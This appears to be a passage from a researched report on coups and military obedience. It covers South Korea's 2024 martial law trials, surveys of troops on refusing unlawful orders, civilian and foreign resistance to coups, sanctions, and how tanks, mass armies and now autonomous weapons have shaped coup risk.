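The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Yoon appealed, saying he had only meant to warn parliament, and prosecutors asked for the death penalty. The Seoul High Court is due to rule on January 26, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

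A separate seven-year sentence against Yoon became final in July 2026. It was for bypassing his cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). In a third case, an appeals court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. The Korea Times (2026), in *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, reports that he had approved drone flights into North Korea, hoping to provoke an attack that would justify martial law.

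Five commanders received prison terms in September 2026 (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (최, 2026) gives the court's reasons.

| Officer | Post in December 2024 | Years | What the court took into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of counterintelligence | 18 | He discussed the plan with Yoon beforehand and tried to arrest politicians |
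| Lee Jin-woo | Head of the Capital Defense Command | 15 | He passed on the order to drag out lawmakers, but told his troops to go unarmed |
| Moon Sang-ho | Head of the intelligence command | 12 | He planned to detain election officials and seize the servers |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff and martial law commander | 10 | He banned political activity, but forbade the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds |
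| Kwak Jong-keun | Head of the Special Warfare Command | 9 | He sent special forces into the assembly, but confessed early and testified consistently |

The court gave Lee only limited credit for the lack of violence, which it attributed to half-hearted soldiers and their field commanders, and to the citizens who resisted them. A month earlier, another panel of the same court had sentenced officers lower in the chain of command. 서울신문's *‘내란 가담’ 군 전직 간부에 중형* (2026) reports terms of five to twelve years, including twelve for Kim Hyun-tae, and some acquittals.

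Colonel Cho's case shows the risk of resisting quietly. In September 2025 the government chose him and Colonel Kim Moon-sang for medals, according to The Asia Business Daily. A special prosecutor had decided not to charge Cho, judging that his response to his orders had been passive or had amounted to refusal. But the newspaper later reported that another team of prosecutors had accused him of taking part in the attempted blockade. His lawyers said he had thought he was in an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and had deliberately kept his men back. Open refusal would have left less room for argument about whether he resisted, but his superiors might have found another officer to cross the bridge.

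South Korea's defence ministry has since looked for a clearer rule. In June 2026 it told parliament that it was considering letting soldiers object to orders of doubtful legality and, in certain cases, refuse them (Hwang, 2026, *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*).

### What American troops say they would do

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops between 13 and 30 June 2025. Carpenter and Santoso report in *Just follow orders or obey the law?* that only 9% said they would obey any order. Asked to describe an unlawful order in their own words, about a quarter wrote about a duty to disobey orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and another 8% mentioned immoral orders. Just over 40% gave specific examples, most often harming civilians.

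Far fewer troops said they would refuse a particular illegal order. Overall, between a third and a half said they would refuse to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or bomb a city. When the survey asked about dropping a nuclear bomb on a civilian city before it asked about the duty to disobey, 69% said they would drop the bomb if ordered to. Among troops who answered the questions about duty first, 56% said they would. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey that order by eight percentage points.

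These are answers to a questionnaire, and refusing a real order has consequences that answering a questionnaire doesn't. Still, the effect of question order suggests that even a brief prompt to think about the law can change what soldiers are willing to do. It also means that the headline figures depend partly on how researchers arrange the survey.

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all of whom had served in the military or the intelligence services, told troops in a video, "You can refuse illegal orders." President Trump called this "seditious behavior, punishable by death", though his press secretary later said he had not meant it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, and moved to reduce his retirement rank and pay. The following month a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, and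 a federal judge blocked the penalty against Kelly.

The lawmakers described the law correctly but made it sound easier to apply than it is. Kelly said in the video that the laws were clear, but Maurer thinks that is true only in the most obvious cases and that most problematic orders are "in shades of gray".

### Lawful but unethical orders

American soldiers receive conflicting instructions about orders that are legal but immoral. Army doctrine says they must disobey an "unlawful or immoral order". But Global Military Justice Reform's *Another must-read from Dan Maurer* (2024) quotes Maurer's view that a soldier who refuses a lawful but immoral order may show moral courage but has no legal defence.

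Some officers were already arguing for wider discretion to refuse orders before Trump's second term. In *When Not to Obey Orders*, Milburn (2019) wrote that an officer's oath, ethics and duty to subordinates may sometimes require disobeying a legal order. Graham Parsons, a philosopher who had just resigned from the US Military Academy, revived the argument in 2025 on the legal website Lawfare. He thinks a politically neutral army must sometimes refuse to attack a president's opponents, even if the order isn't plainly illegal. He would limit officers to passive refusal and have them accept punishment.

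Schake replied that almost nobody in the military is qualified to judge which lawful orders damage democracy. She argued that an officer who receives a lawful order can obey or resign. Smith (2025), in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination*, warned that Parsons would give officers a veto over elected government. He asked whether generals could have refused to invade Iraq in 2003 because they thought preventive war unconstitutional. He also pointed to Egypt and Thailand, where armies overthrew governments in the name of protecting society, and noted that deliberately slow compliance is punishable.

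Parsons (2025), in *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too*, used South Korea to answer his critics. He argued that ordinary soldiers could not have known that night that Yoon's declaration was legally defective, so his critics would have to tell the soldiers to attack the assembly. This is less damaging than he thinks, because Smith accepts that troops should refuse an order to launch a coup. Even if the order to deploy looked lawful, an order to stop the assembly from voting was much harder to defend, since the constitution gave the assembly the power to end martial law. Parsons and Smith disagree more sharply about cases such as sending troops to monitor polling stations, where an order could be lawful and still serve one party.

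American soldiers can refuse an order that plainly violates human dignity, such as one to kill civilians, but they cannot refuse to fight on the grounds that a war is illegal. In *Reforming Military Obedience*, Nohle proposes changing the law to let them refuse any order that they honestly and reasonably believe exceeds the government's legal powers, including one to invade an ally, for example by seizing Greenland from Denmark. Courts could then review the refusal.

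Her proposal partly avoids the objection that it would give officers a veto, because it depends on existing law rather than an officer's conscience. But courts would usually rule long after the invasion, and lawyers often disagree about whether a war is legal. Nohle replies that people tend to obey too much, even without a legal duty, so a right to refuse would not lead to chaos. That seems plausible for privates, but it is less reassuring about generals, because a few of them could halt a policy by refusing together.

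*The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver, 2026) traces the dispute over such orders to a contradiction in the officer's role. Officers see themselves as professionals, like doctors, with a code of ethics. That code tells them to obey lawful orders, because civilians are in charge, but also to refuse unethical ones, because civilians can misuse the army. During six months at a military college and in interviews with people who write army doctrine, Braver found an influential view that officers should refuse lawful but unethical orders because they swear loyalty to the Constitution and not to the president. He thinks this view permits too much refusal, and would limit it to orders that are "illegal or manifestly unethical" and require officers to report their refusal at once and risk punishment.

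The Algiers revolt is a hard case for any ethical standard. The order to withdraw probably seemed manifestly unethical to officers who had made promises to Algerians fighting on the French side, and other Algerians did kill many of those fighters after independence. Braver and Parsons would still rule out seizing a city, but not necessarily refusing to withdraw.

### When soldiers obey

Judging by the UMass figures, refusals would probably stop an operation that needs many particular people. If it needs ten, and each would independently refuse with probability one third, all ten cooperate only 1.7% of the time. But a commander who can choose any ten from a hundred soldiers should easily find enough willing ones.

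Refusal is more effective when it spreads. Carpenter and Santoso cite research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who found that troops find it easier to disobey when others do, and that open refusal works best. Quiet delay protects an officer better but encourages others less, because they may not recognize it as refusal. For example, a commander elsewhere in Seoul could not tell whether the soldiers at the Seogang Bridge had refused to advance or were stuck in traffic.

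Routine also makes obedience more likely. Maurer suggests, from his own experience, that soldiers rarely question an order to do a familiar task when it comes from someone much more senior whom they trust. The United States carried out at least 35 strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs in 2025. Most expert commentators thought the strikes were illegal, but Maurer points out that a drone operator could not have learned this from the official description of a superior's order. The head of the regional command, who had expressed reservations, retired early, and the strikes continued.

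South Korea's army had obeyed in May 1980, when paratroopers attacked protesters in Gwangju and killed many of them. The official death toll is more than 160. Amnesty International attributes the different behaviour in 2024 to decades of accountability. Courts did convict two former presidents, both ex-generals, in 1996 over the coup and the massacre, although a presidential pardon freed them the next year. The circumstances also differed, because the army had cut off Gwangju and censored the news in 1980, while people outside the assembly were livestreaming the soldiers in 2024.

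In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army into Beijing against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and a military court sent him to prison for five years. His army entered the city under other commanders in June and was among the units that opened fire.

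## Resistance by the public and foreign governments

When troops first tried to enter Beijing, on the night of 19 May 1989, residents surrounded their trucks and argued with them until they withdrew. When the army tried again on 3 June, troops shot their way through the crowds.

Soldiers who find a crowd in their path must choose between shooting and stopping. In the earlier example, a commander joined a coup once he put its chance of success above 0.48. If joining also means firing on civilians, and this subtracts 5 points whoever wins, the threshold rises to 16/23, about 0.70. The deduction is smaller for soldiers who believe the people in front of them are dangerous rebels, as China's government described the protesters.

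Civilians can also resist a coup by refusing to work, which takes longer but doesn't require confrontation. Plotters who hold every ministry still can't govern if nobody runs the trains or processes payments.

### Germany, 1920

In early 1920 the German government, which had to shrink its army under the Treaty of Versailles, ordered a naval brigade to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz sent the brigade into Berlin instead. On 13 March the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp proclaimed himself chancellor, and the elected government fled. According to *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch in Berlin 1920* (German History in Documents and Images), some officers refused to obey the plotters, but the army did nothing to stop the putsch.

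German unions called a general strike against the Kapp Putsch of March 1920. Thousands of workers in Berlin stopped work before the official call reached them, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, and the unions exempted only the waterworks, hospitals and sickness funds. Riddell (2021), in *1920*, puts the number of strikers across Germany at 12 million. By 15 March public life in Berlin was at a standstill. According to German History in Documents and Images, ministry officials ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to pay him. The putsch's leaders, Kapp and Lüttwitz, gave up on 17 March.

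Loyal troops played almost no part in Berlin, so the Kapp Putsch is about the best evidence that civilians can defeat a coup by themselves. But the historian Richard Watt, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *The Kapp Putsch*, attributes the coup's failure to Kapp's "total incompetence" as well as the strike. Army units elsewhere in Germany were split, and some were waiting to see what happened. As chancellor, Kapp couldn't get an order typed or a bill paid, which gave these units little reason to join him.

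The unions kept the strike going until 22 March to win political demands, and in some industrial areas the restored government used troops to suppress it. Germany had strong unions and an industrial capital. A general strike would put much less pressure on a junta in a country where most people farm their own land.

### Turkey, 2016

During a coup attempt on the evening of 15 July 2016, Turkish soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul, and the plotters seized the chief of the general staff. After midnight, President Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk and asked people to go to the squares and airports, and mosques repeated the call over their loudspeakers. Crowds climbed onto tanks and filled Istanbul's main airport, where the soldiers withdrew. Soldiers on one of the bridges opened fire and held out until morning. About 250 people died that night, not counting the plotters.

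The plotters were already in trouble before the crowds came out, so the crowds don't deserve all the credit for defeating the coup. The plotters had started hours early because they feared the intelligence service had discovered them. The military later said that only about 1.5% of its personnel took part. The general commanding the army in Istanbul condemned the coup, and police special forces fought the plotters in Ankara.

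Loyal forces would probably have won without the crowds, though more slowly and perhaps after heavier fighting between army units. The crowds made the plotters' weakness obvious and left soldiers who had believed they were on an exercise with no good options. In Berlin in 1920, by contrast, there was no loyal force to defeat the plotters.

Defeating a coup did not make Turkey more democratic. Erdoğan declared a state of emergency, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and won a referendum in 2017 that greatly expanded his powers.

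### When protest leads to a coup

Mass protest against a government can encourage officers to overthrow it. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, cite half a dozen studies that found coups more likely during popular mobilisation. In their own data, 13% of coup attempts happened in the same calendar year as a large non-violent campaign for regime change, and about 40% happened within a four-year window of one.

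Officers who act against a ruler rarely fail once protests are large enough to threaten the regime. In *Revolutions and the Military*, Koehler and Albrecht (2019) identified 77 uprisings against undemocratic governments between 1945 and 2014. Each involved more than 50,000 people or 3% of the population, drew on several social groups and usually lasted at least a week. The military attempted a coup in 22 of them and succeeded every time. Senior commanders led 18 of these coups. Koehler and Albrecht argue that the officers were mostly sacrificing the ruler to save the regime, as Egypt's generals did when they removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011.

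Gläßel, González and Scharpf (2020), in *Grist to the mill of subversion*, studied governments fighting insurgencies between 1950 and 2005 and found that strikes raised the risk of a coup, while demonstrations, riots and guerrilla attacks did not. Soldiers fighting rebels tend to see a strike as a sign that the enemy is winning over the population. Business owners lose money during the strike and want it ended, so they back a coup. This happened in Argentina before the coup of 1976. In Venezuela in the mid-1960s, the insurgents failed to mobilise workers, so business leaders had no reason to conspire, and the army did not seize power.

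### Benin and Niger

Foreign governments usually respond after a coup is over, by suspending the new rulers from regional bodies, cutting aid or imposing sanctions. In Benin in December 2025, they responded to a coup while it was still going on.

Before dawn on 7 December, soldiers attacked the residence of Benin's president, Patrice Talon, and nearly captured him, according to an AFP report in Gulf News. They took the army chief hostage, and some announced on state television that Talon was no longer in power. Their complaints included worsening security in the north, where jihadists were active. The government twice asked Nigeria for air support, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nigerian president praises military for helping foil Benin coup attempt* (2025). Nigerian jets struck the plotters' positions the same day. The West African bloc ECOWAS then sent troops from Nigeria, Ghana, Ivory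 Coast and Sierra Leone.

*Benin coup attempt exposes Nigeria's waning power* (Jamiu, 2025) credits Benin's own army with foiling the coup within hours, with support from Nigeria and France. The air strikes probably influenced commanders who had not yet chosen a side the most, because the strikes made it very hard to believe that the coup would succeed.

ECOWAS had tried to be just as firm with Niger in 2023. Four days after the presidential guard detained President Bazoum, ECOWAS closed borders, froze Niger's assets and gave the junta a week to restore him or face possible force. Nigeria cut off electricity exports. The deadline passed, but ECOWAS sent no troops.

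| | Benin, 2025 | Niger, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The president | Free and in charge of his government | A prisoner of his own guard |
| The army | Fought the plotters | Declared support for them within a day |
| Neighbouring states | None openly backed the plotters | Mali and Burkina Faso called intervention an act of war against them |
| Foreign force | Arrived within hours | Threatened but never sent |
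| Result | The president stayed | The junta stayed and left ECOWAS |

In Benin, ECOWAS had to help an army that was already fighting the coup, whereas in Niger it would have had to invade. Its threat to use force in Niger also came days after the uncommitted units had chosen sides. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger in February 2024 without having restored Bazoum to office.

Obasi, in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, calls the Benin operation ECOWAS's firmest stand since 2017, when it forced out Yahya Jammeh, the Gambian ruler who had refused to leave office after losing an election. Some Nigerians complained that their government had responded faster to Benin's crisis than to armed groups at home.

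The rescue also strengthened a government that had been restricting the opposition. Benin's largest opposition party could not field a candidate in the 2026 presidential election. Amoussou (2026) reports in *Coup d'État déjoué au Bénin* that in July 2026 a court sentenced the journalist Angela Kpeidja to two years in prison, half of it suspended, for two Facebook posts written during the coup attempt.

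### Do penalties deter coups?

The African Union suspends governments that take power in a coup, and its democracy charter bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that follow. Brice Oligui Nguema of Gabon and Mamady Doumbouya of Guinea both stood anyway in 2025 and won. American law requires aid to stop after a coup against an elected government. When Egypt's army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013, the Obama administration avoided the word "coup" and aid continued, according to *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*.

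*Coups and Democracy* (2013), by Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans, makes the best-known case for penalties. It argues that Western pressure after the Cold War changed what coup leaders did with power. In an earlier version, in *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011), a plotter first decides whether to attempt a coup and then, if it succeeds, whether to keep power or hold elections.

Suppose an officer values the present government at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a coup has a 0.5 chance of success. He values keeping power at 1 but has only a 0.8 chance of keeping it, so the coup is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and he attempts it. Now suppose donors threaten to withhold the money that pays his troops, which cuts his chance of keeping power to 0.3. He values an elected government at 0.4, so after a coup he would hold elections. The coup is then worth only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and he stays loyal.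 Another officer, whose views are closer to the voters', values an elected government at 0.7. For him the coup is worth 0.35, so he goes ahead and then holds elections.

Donor pressure should therefore prevent some coups and shorten the rule of other coup leaders. The evidence that it shortens their rule is fairly good. Countries held competitive elections within five years after 25% of the 167 successful coups between 1960 and 1990, and after 74% of the 43 between 1991 and 2004. In the later period, countries that depended more on Western aid held elections sooner, which was not the case during the Cold War.

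Deterrence is harder to establish. *A coup for democracy?* (Goemans, 2014) reports that the number of coups fell sharply after 1992, as the theory predicts. But the superpowers also stopped sponsoring coups around then, so comparing the years before and after 1992 can't separate the two explanations.

The coups since 2020 give little sign that foreign sanctions deter officers. On 9 January 2022 ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali and froze Malian assets because the junta had postponed elections. Two weeks later officers in neighbouring Burkina Faso overthrew their president. Marinov and Goemans's theory offers an explanation, since aid cuts were effective in the 1990s partly because the Soviet collapse had left poor countries with no alternative to Western donors. By contrast, Gulf monarchies promised Egypt about $12 billion soon after the 2013 coup, and Russia has supplied the Sahel's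 juntas with weapons and soldiers.

Armed intervention, by contrast, lowers the chance that the coup succeeds. If the first officer in the example expected foreign jets to cut that chance from 0.5 to 0.25, the coup would be worth 0.2 to him even if no one threatened to cut aid. No coup succeeded anywhere in the year after the Benin operation, but none succeeded in 2024 either, so it is too early to credit Nigeria's air force for that.

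### Coups against dictators

If some coups remove dictators and bring democracy, punishing every coup could do harm. In February 2010 soldiers in Niger overthrew President Mamadou Tandja, who had dissolved parliament and extended his term. The soldiers held elections within about a year and handed over power.

Thyne and Powell (2016), in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy*, studied authoritarian countries between 1950 and 2008 and concluded that coups promote democratisation. They argue that new rulers hold elections quickly to gain legitimacy and revive the economy. Other political scientists find that coups against dictators usually produce another dictatorship, often a more repressive one.

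The disagreement is mostly about how to count the outcomes of coups. Of the successful coups against dictatorships between 1990 and 2015, about 40% led to democracy within two years and half led to a new dictatorship. Thyne and Powell's test measures only whether a country became a democracy, so it misses cases in which one dictatorship replaced another.

The results also depend on what researchers compare. Military dictatorships have more coups than other dictatorships and also give up power sooner, so a study that doesn't account for this may credit coups with elections that would have happened anyway. Comparing each regime only with itself at other times solves that problem, but it leaves out juntas so brief that their whole rule fell within a year or two of a coup, such as Niger's junta of 2010. There are so few cases that leaving out a handful changes the results.

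A country can also hold elections after a coup without becoming much more democratic. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2016) reports that countries with coups since 1991 gained, on average, less than one point on a 21-point democracy scale over the next five years.

Studies disagree on whether coups during popular uprisings lead to democracy. Koehler and Albrecht added these coups to Thyne and Powell's model and concluded that they promote autocracy, while ordinary coups still helped democracy. But Dahl and Gleditsch find that coups lead to democratic change mainly when people have mobilised. In their figures for non-democracies, a successful coup alone lowers the democracy score by about 1 point in the first year, mobilisation alone raises it by 1.1, and the two together raise it by about 1.7.

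Part of the gap comes from definitions. Dahl and Gleditsch count campaigns as small as just over 1,000 people and any change in the score, and they include protests before or after the coup. In Portugal in 1974, for example, the huge crowds came out after the captains had acted. Koehler and Albrecht count only mass uprisings already under way at the time of the coup, and ask whether the country became a democracy.

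Koehler and Albrecht's conclusion is also stronger than their numbers support. Added together, their coefficients imply that an uprising without a coup multiplies the odds of democratisation by about 8.6. An uprising with a coup multiplies them by about 2.1, roughly the same as a coup without an uprising. So a country that has a coup during an uprising loses most of that increase, but is still more likely to democratise than a country with neither.

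It still makes more sense for foreign governments to penalise every junta, even those that overthrow dictators, and to lift the penalties once the junta has held a free election and left office. Nearly every plotter says he is removing a tyrant, and foreign governments have to respond before they know whether he will hold elections. If Marinov and Goemans are right, coup leaders hold elections largely because they fear losing aid, so donors who excused promising coups would remove a main reason for their leaders to hold elections. Niger's junta held a free election and left office in 2011, though its members first secured immunity for themselves.

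## What earlier military technology did to coup risk

*How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) found that armies with more armour attempt fewer coups. This may seem surprising, since tanks shelled Chile's presidential palace in the coup of 1973 and occupied the ministries in Athens in the coup of 1967.

### Tanks and coup attempts

The study measured *mechanization* as the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground troops and compared it with Powell and Thyne's record of coup attempts. The data covered 6,153 country-years from 1979 to 2019, of which 155 (2.5%) had at least one attempt. The study estimated how the risk of an attempt varied with mechanization, holding constant military spending, income, population, type of regime, recent conflict and the time since the last coup.

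For an army with no armoured vehicles, the predicted chance of a coup attempt was 3.5% a year. With about three vehicles per 100 troops, a level that only a quarter of country-years exceed, it was 1.8%. At the highest levels of mechanization, it was about 0.6%. These predictions come from the 4,415 country-years, none later than 2014, that had data on every control variable.

The theories that compare a coup to a battle, a vote or a coordination game make different predictions about tanks. If a coup is like a battle, tanks should encourage plotters, who can use them to cross the capital under armour and outgun the palace guard. If it is like a vote, tanks should discourage coups by keeping officers contented. Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to give their armies modern tanks and aircraft to keep officers contented, and added that learning to use them would keep officers busy.

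Choulis and colleagues favour the third account, in which officers' main fear is that the army will split and fight itself. Tanks make such a fight much bloodier. They also make it harder to present the army with a finished coup before anyone can resist. Armoured units need a lot of space, so their bases are usually outside the capital, and people notice a column of tanks on its way in. Senior officers also know roughly how many vehicles each unit has, which makes it harder for plotters to exaggerate their strength.

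The officer from earlier sections would gain 10 from a successful coup and lose 4 from a failed one. With an even chance of success, a coup is worth 3 to him. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that the army splits. If both sides have only rifles and he would lose a further 2 from the fighting, the coup is worth 2.4. If both have tanks and he would lose a further 10, it is worth nothing. But if tanks also raised his chance of success to 70%, the coup would be worth 2.8, slightly more than with rifles. In theory, then, tanks could either raise or lower the risk of a coup.

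More tanks are associated with fewer coup attempts, which counts against the battle account. Mechanization also made no difference to whether an attempt succeeded, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because plotters tend to wait for acceptable odds whatever equipment the army has.

It is harder to rule out the explanation that tanks are linked to fewer coups because they keep officers content. Choulis and colleagues point out that the link remains when they hold constant total military spending and spending per soldier, so tanks aren't just a sign of a generous budget. But Huntington's argument was about the equipment itself, and of two armies with the same budget, the one that spends more of it on tanks might still have happier officers. A better objection to this explanation is that tanks also make the army stronger, and officers who are happy today may not be happy in five years.

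Nobody has measured how much bloodshed officers expected, so the case for the coordination account rests partly on examples. In Kabul in March 1990, General Shahnawaz Tanai's tank brigade fought the armoured units of a paramilitary police force, and his coup failed. In Turkey in 2016, civilians blocked the gates of some bases to keep tanks from getting out. These examples show how tanks can make a coup go wrong, but they don't show that tanks deter officers from trying. Ghana's plotters may have understood the problem in 1966, when they attacked President Nkrumah's residence with infantry to avoid detection.

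### How far to trust the result

The study by Choulis and colleagues was observational, so something other than tanks could explain why countries with more of them had fewer coups. Armies with many tanks tend to belong to richer states with foreign enemies, and these states might have few coups anyway. The researchers controlled for wealth and, in further tests, for wars, rivalries and territorial disputes, and the link held each time. They could not control for differences that nobody has measured, such as how firmly officers believe in civilian rule.

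Comparing each country only with itself over time, as Gassebner and colleagues did, would remove many of those differences. Choulis and colleagues did not use this method because mechanization changes too slowly within a country for it to work well. Their result therefore mostly shows that countries with many tanks have fewer coup attempts than countries with few. It is weaker evidence that buying tanks lowers a country's coup risk.

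Coup risk could also influence how many tanks a country has, since a ruler who fears his officers may refuse to buy them tanks. The researchers tested for this with a model that allows influence in both directions and still found the link, but such models depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

The researchers also had no data on which units held the vehicles. If a loyal guard near the palace had most of them, the tanks would protect the ruler by counterbalancing the army. Controlling for heavily armed counterweights did not change the result, and the researchers argue that armies usually spread their armour around because they need it against foreign enemies.

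Adding mechanization to the model barely improves its predictions of particular coups. The average score rose from 0.817 to 0.822, on a standard scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, and in three of ten trials the model did better without mechanization. The other variables probably carry much of the same information.

Even if tanks do prevent coups, they may leave a government more vulnerable to insurgents. Choulis and colleagues cite earlier research which found that mechanized armies do worse against insurgencies. This could undo some of the protection against coups, since a failing war against insurgents turned Burkina Faso's officers against two leaders in 2022.

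### Railways and the mass army

Tanks changed what would happen if soldiers fought each other, while other inventions changed how many soldiers a state needed. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, covering the 443 country-years in which one of them was at war.

| Century | Average wartime force | Average share of population |
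|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Before railways, an army mostly had to eat what it could find. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Trains could carry food and ammunition for millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them. France first used railways on a large scale in war in 1859, and wartime forces after that date were about two million larger on average. To check whether railways were responsible, Onorato and colleagues compared Britain's army with its navy, which had no use for trains at sea. Between 1813 and 1917, the navy grew by a little over 150% and the army by 1,231%.

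The great powers as a group did not field significantly larger forces after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army. France declared in 1793 that every citizen could be called to fight, but Napoleon soon let richer men pay for substitutes again. Conscription without such exemptions mostly came later, in Austria-Hungary in 1868, Russia in 1874 and France in 1905, though Prussia adopted it in 1813.

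Wartime forces shrank again after about 1970, by an average of more than a million troops. Onorato and colleagues think precision weapons made huge armies less useful, because a missile can destroy a target without thousands of men advancing on it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on railways. The great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between cruise missiles and smaller forces disappears when the two world wars are left out, while the railway result mostly holds.

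### Votes and taxes in return for service

A government that needs millions of soldiers also needs them to fight willingly. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) argue that this gave ruling elites a reason to promise ordinary men a share of wealth and power. Canada did something similar in 1917, when it needed conscripts for the First World War and conscription was unpopular. A new law gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21.

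The best test is in *The Martial Origins of Democracy* by Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), a study of countries where some men still lacked the vote. Without conscription, the chance that a country would extend the vote to more men was about 1.5% a year, in war or peace. With conscription it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. Conscription had no such link with votes for women, whom almost no state conscripted, so a general trend towards reform is a less likely explanation. But the whole sample contains only 47 extensions, so the wartime figure rests on few cases.

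Other researchers think governments extended the vote because they feared revolution. *Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski, 2009) concludes that the poorer classes fought their way into politics. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) found that in western Europe between 1820 and 1938, one more revolutionary event abroad raised the odds of a major voting reform by 75%. In one of its models, being at war was associated with a rise of three or four percentage points in the share of people who could vote, but in the other, war had no significant effect on when reforms happened.

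Both explanations could be right, since a government may fear its own soldiers. Ingesson and colleagues tried to separate the two. If rulers feared armed conscripts, reform should go beyond voting rights and come mainly after a war, when the men are home and no longer facing an enemy. The researchers found no link between conscription and wider moves to democracy, even just after wars. This suggests a narrower bargain, in which men got the vote in return for risking their lives.

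Giving people the vote may also help states raise larger armies. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies at war mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other great powers did, possibly because people who have a say in government are more willing to fight for it.

The evidence on taxes is stronger. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that when poor men were risking their lives, voters demanded that the rich pay more tax. According to The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, the top income tax rate in advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War rose from 4% in 1913 to 63%. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) found that mass mobilisation also led to higher inheritance taxes, while giving more people the vote had little effect by itself.

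The bargain worked better in some countries than in others. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, find that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the means to block the increase. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* adds that countries with badly damaged factories and other capital raised these taxes much less, because their governments wanted the rich to invest in rebuilding.

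Citizens' bargaining power did not protect their governments from coups by officers. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies were no less likely to suffer a coup than those with professional ones. Conscripts served in the armies that overthrew governments in Greece in 1967, Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976. The conscripts who resisted the French generals in Algeria appear to be an exception. Elsewhere, career officers gave the orders, and conscripts may have supported the coup or been unable to organise a refusal.

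### From tanks to autonomous weapons

An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Tanks seem to have reduced coups, but that is not a good reason to expect autonomous weapons to do the same, because mechanized armies still relied on many soldiers. Even an army at the 75th percentile of mechanization had more than thirty soldiers for every armoured vehicle. The vehicles' crews could also refuse to drive on or change sides. In Moscow in August 1991, a few of the tank crews the plotters had sent in turned to defend the Russian parliament.

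Choulis and colleagues argue that tanks deter coups because officers don't want soldiers to kill other soldiers. If they are right, autonomous weapons could have the opposite effect. If machines did most of the fighting, the officer in the example might put the loss from a split at 2 again instead of 10, and the coup would again be worth 2.4 to him. The loss would not fall to zero, because a battle between machines in a capital could still kill many people and wreck the army that the winner hoped to command.

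Officers would also find it harder to judge each other's strength with drones than with tanks, because they could count the drones without knowing whose commands the machines would accept. That uncertainty might frighten plotters, or it might let a small group with access to the controls bluff everyone else. We can't tell from the history of tanks which is more likely, since control of a tank always depended on the people inside it.

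The history of conscription is also a limited guide to the effects of automation. It suggests that needing many soldiers gives little protection against a coup, but the studies compare conscripts with professional soldiers, and both can disobey. No country in these studies had an army that could fight without soldiers.

Scheve expects citizens' bargaining power to weaken. He told Stanford News, in *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, that future wars are more likely to involve drones and professional soldiers than mass armies, which removes a powerful argument for taxing the rich heavily. Voting rights may outlast the military need that helped create them. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later but kept the voting age at 18.

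## How automation could remove the need for soldiers' consent

In late 2026, every army still needed soldiers to fight, though several were giving more of their soldiers' work to machines. The effect on coups depends on which work the machines take over. A soldier who gets advice from software can still refuse an order, but a machine that replaces him might carry it out.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

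*Decision-support* software sorts intelligence, proposes targets or plans deliveries, and leaves people to act on the results. *Remotely operated* weapons, such as most military drones, have human pilots elsewhere. An *autonomous* weapon still needs one person to activate it, but nobody has to agree to each shot.

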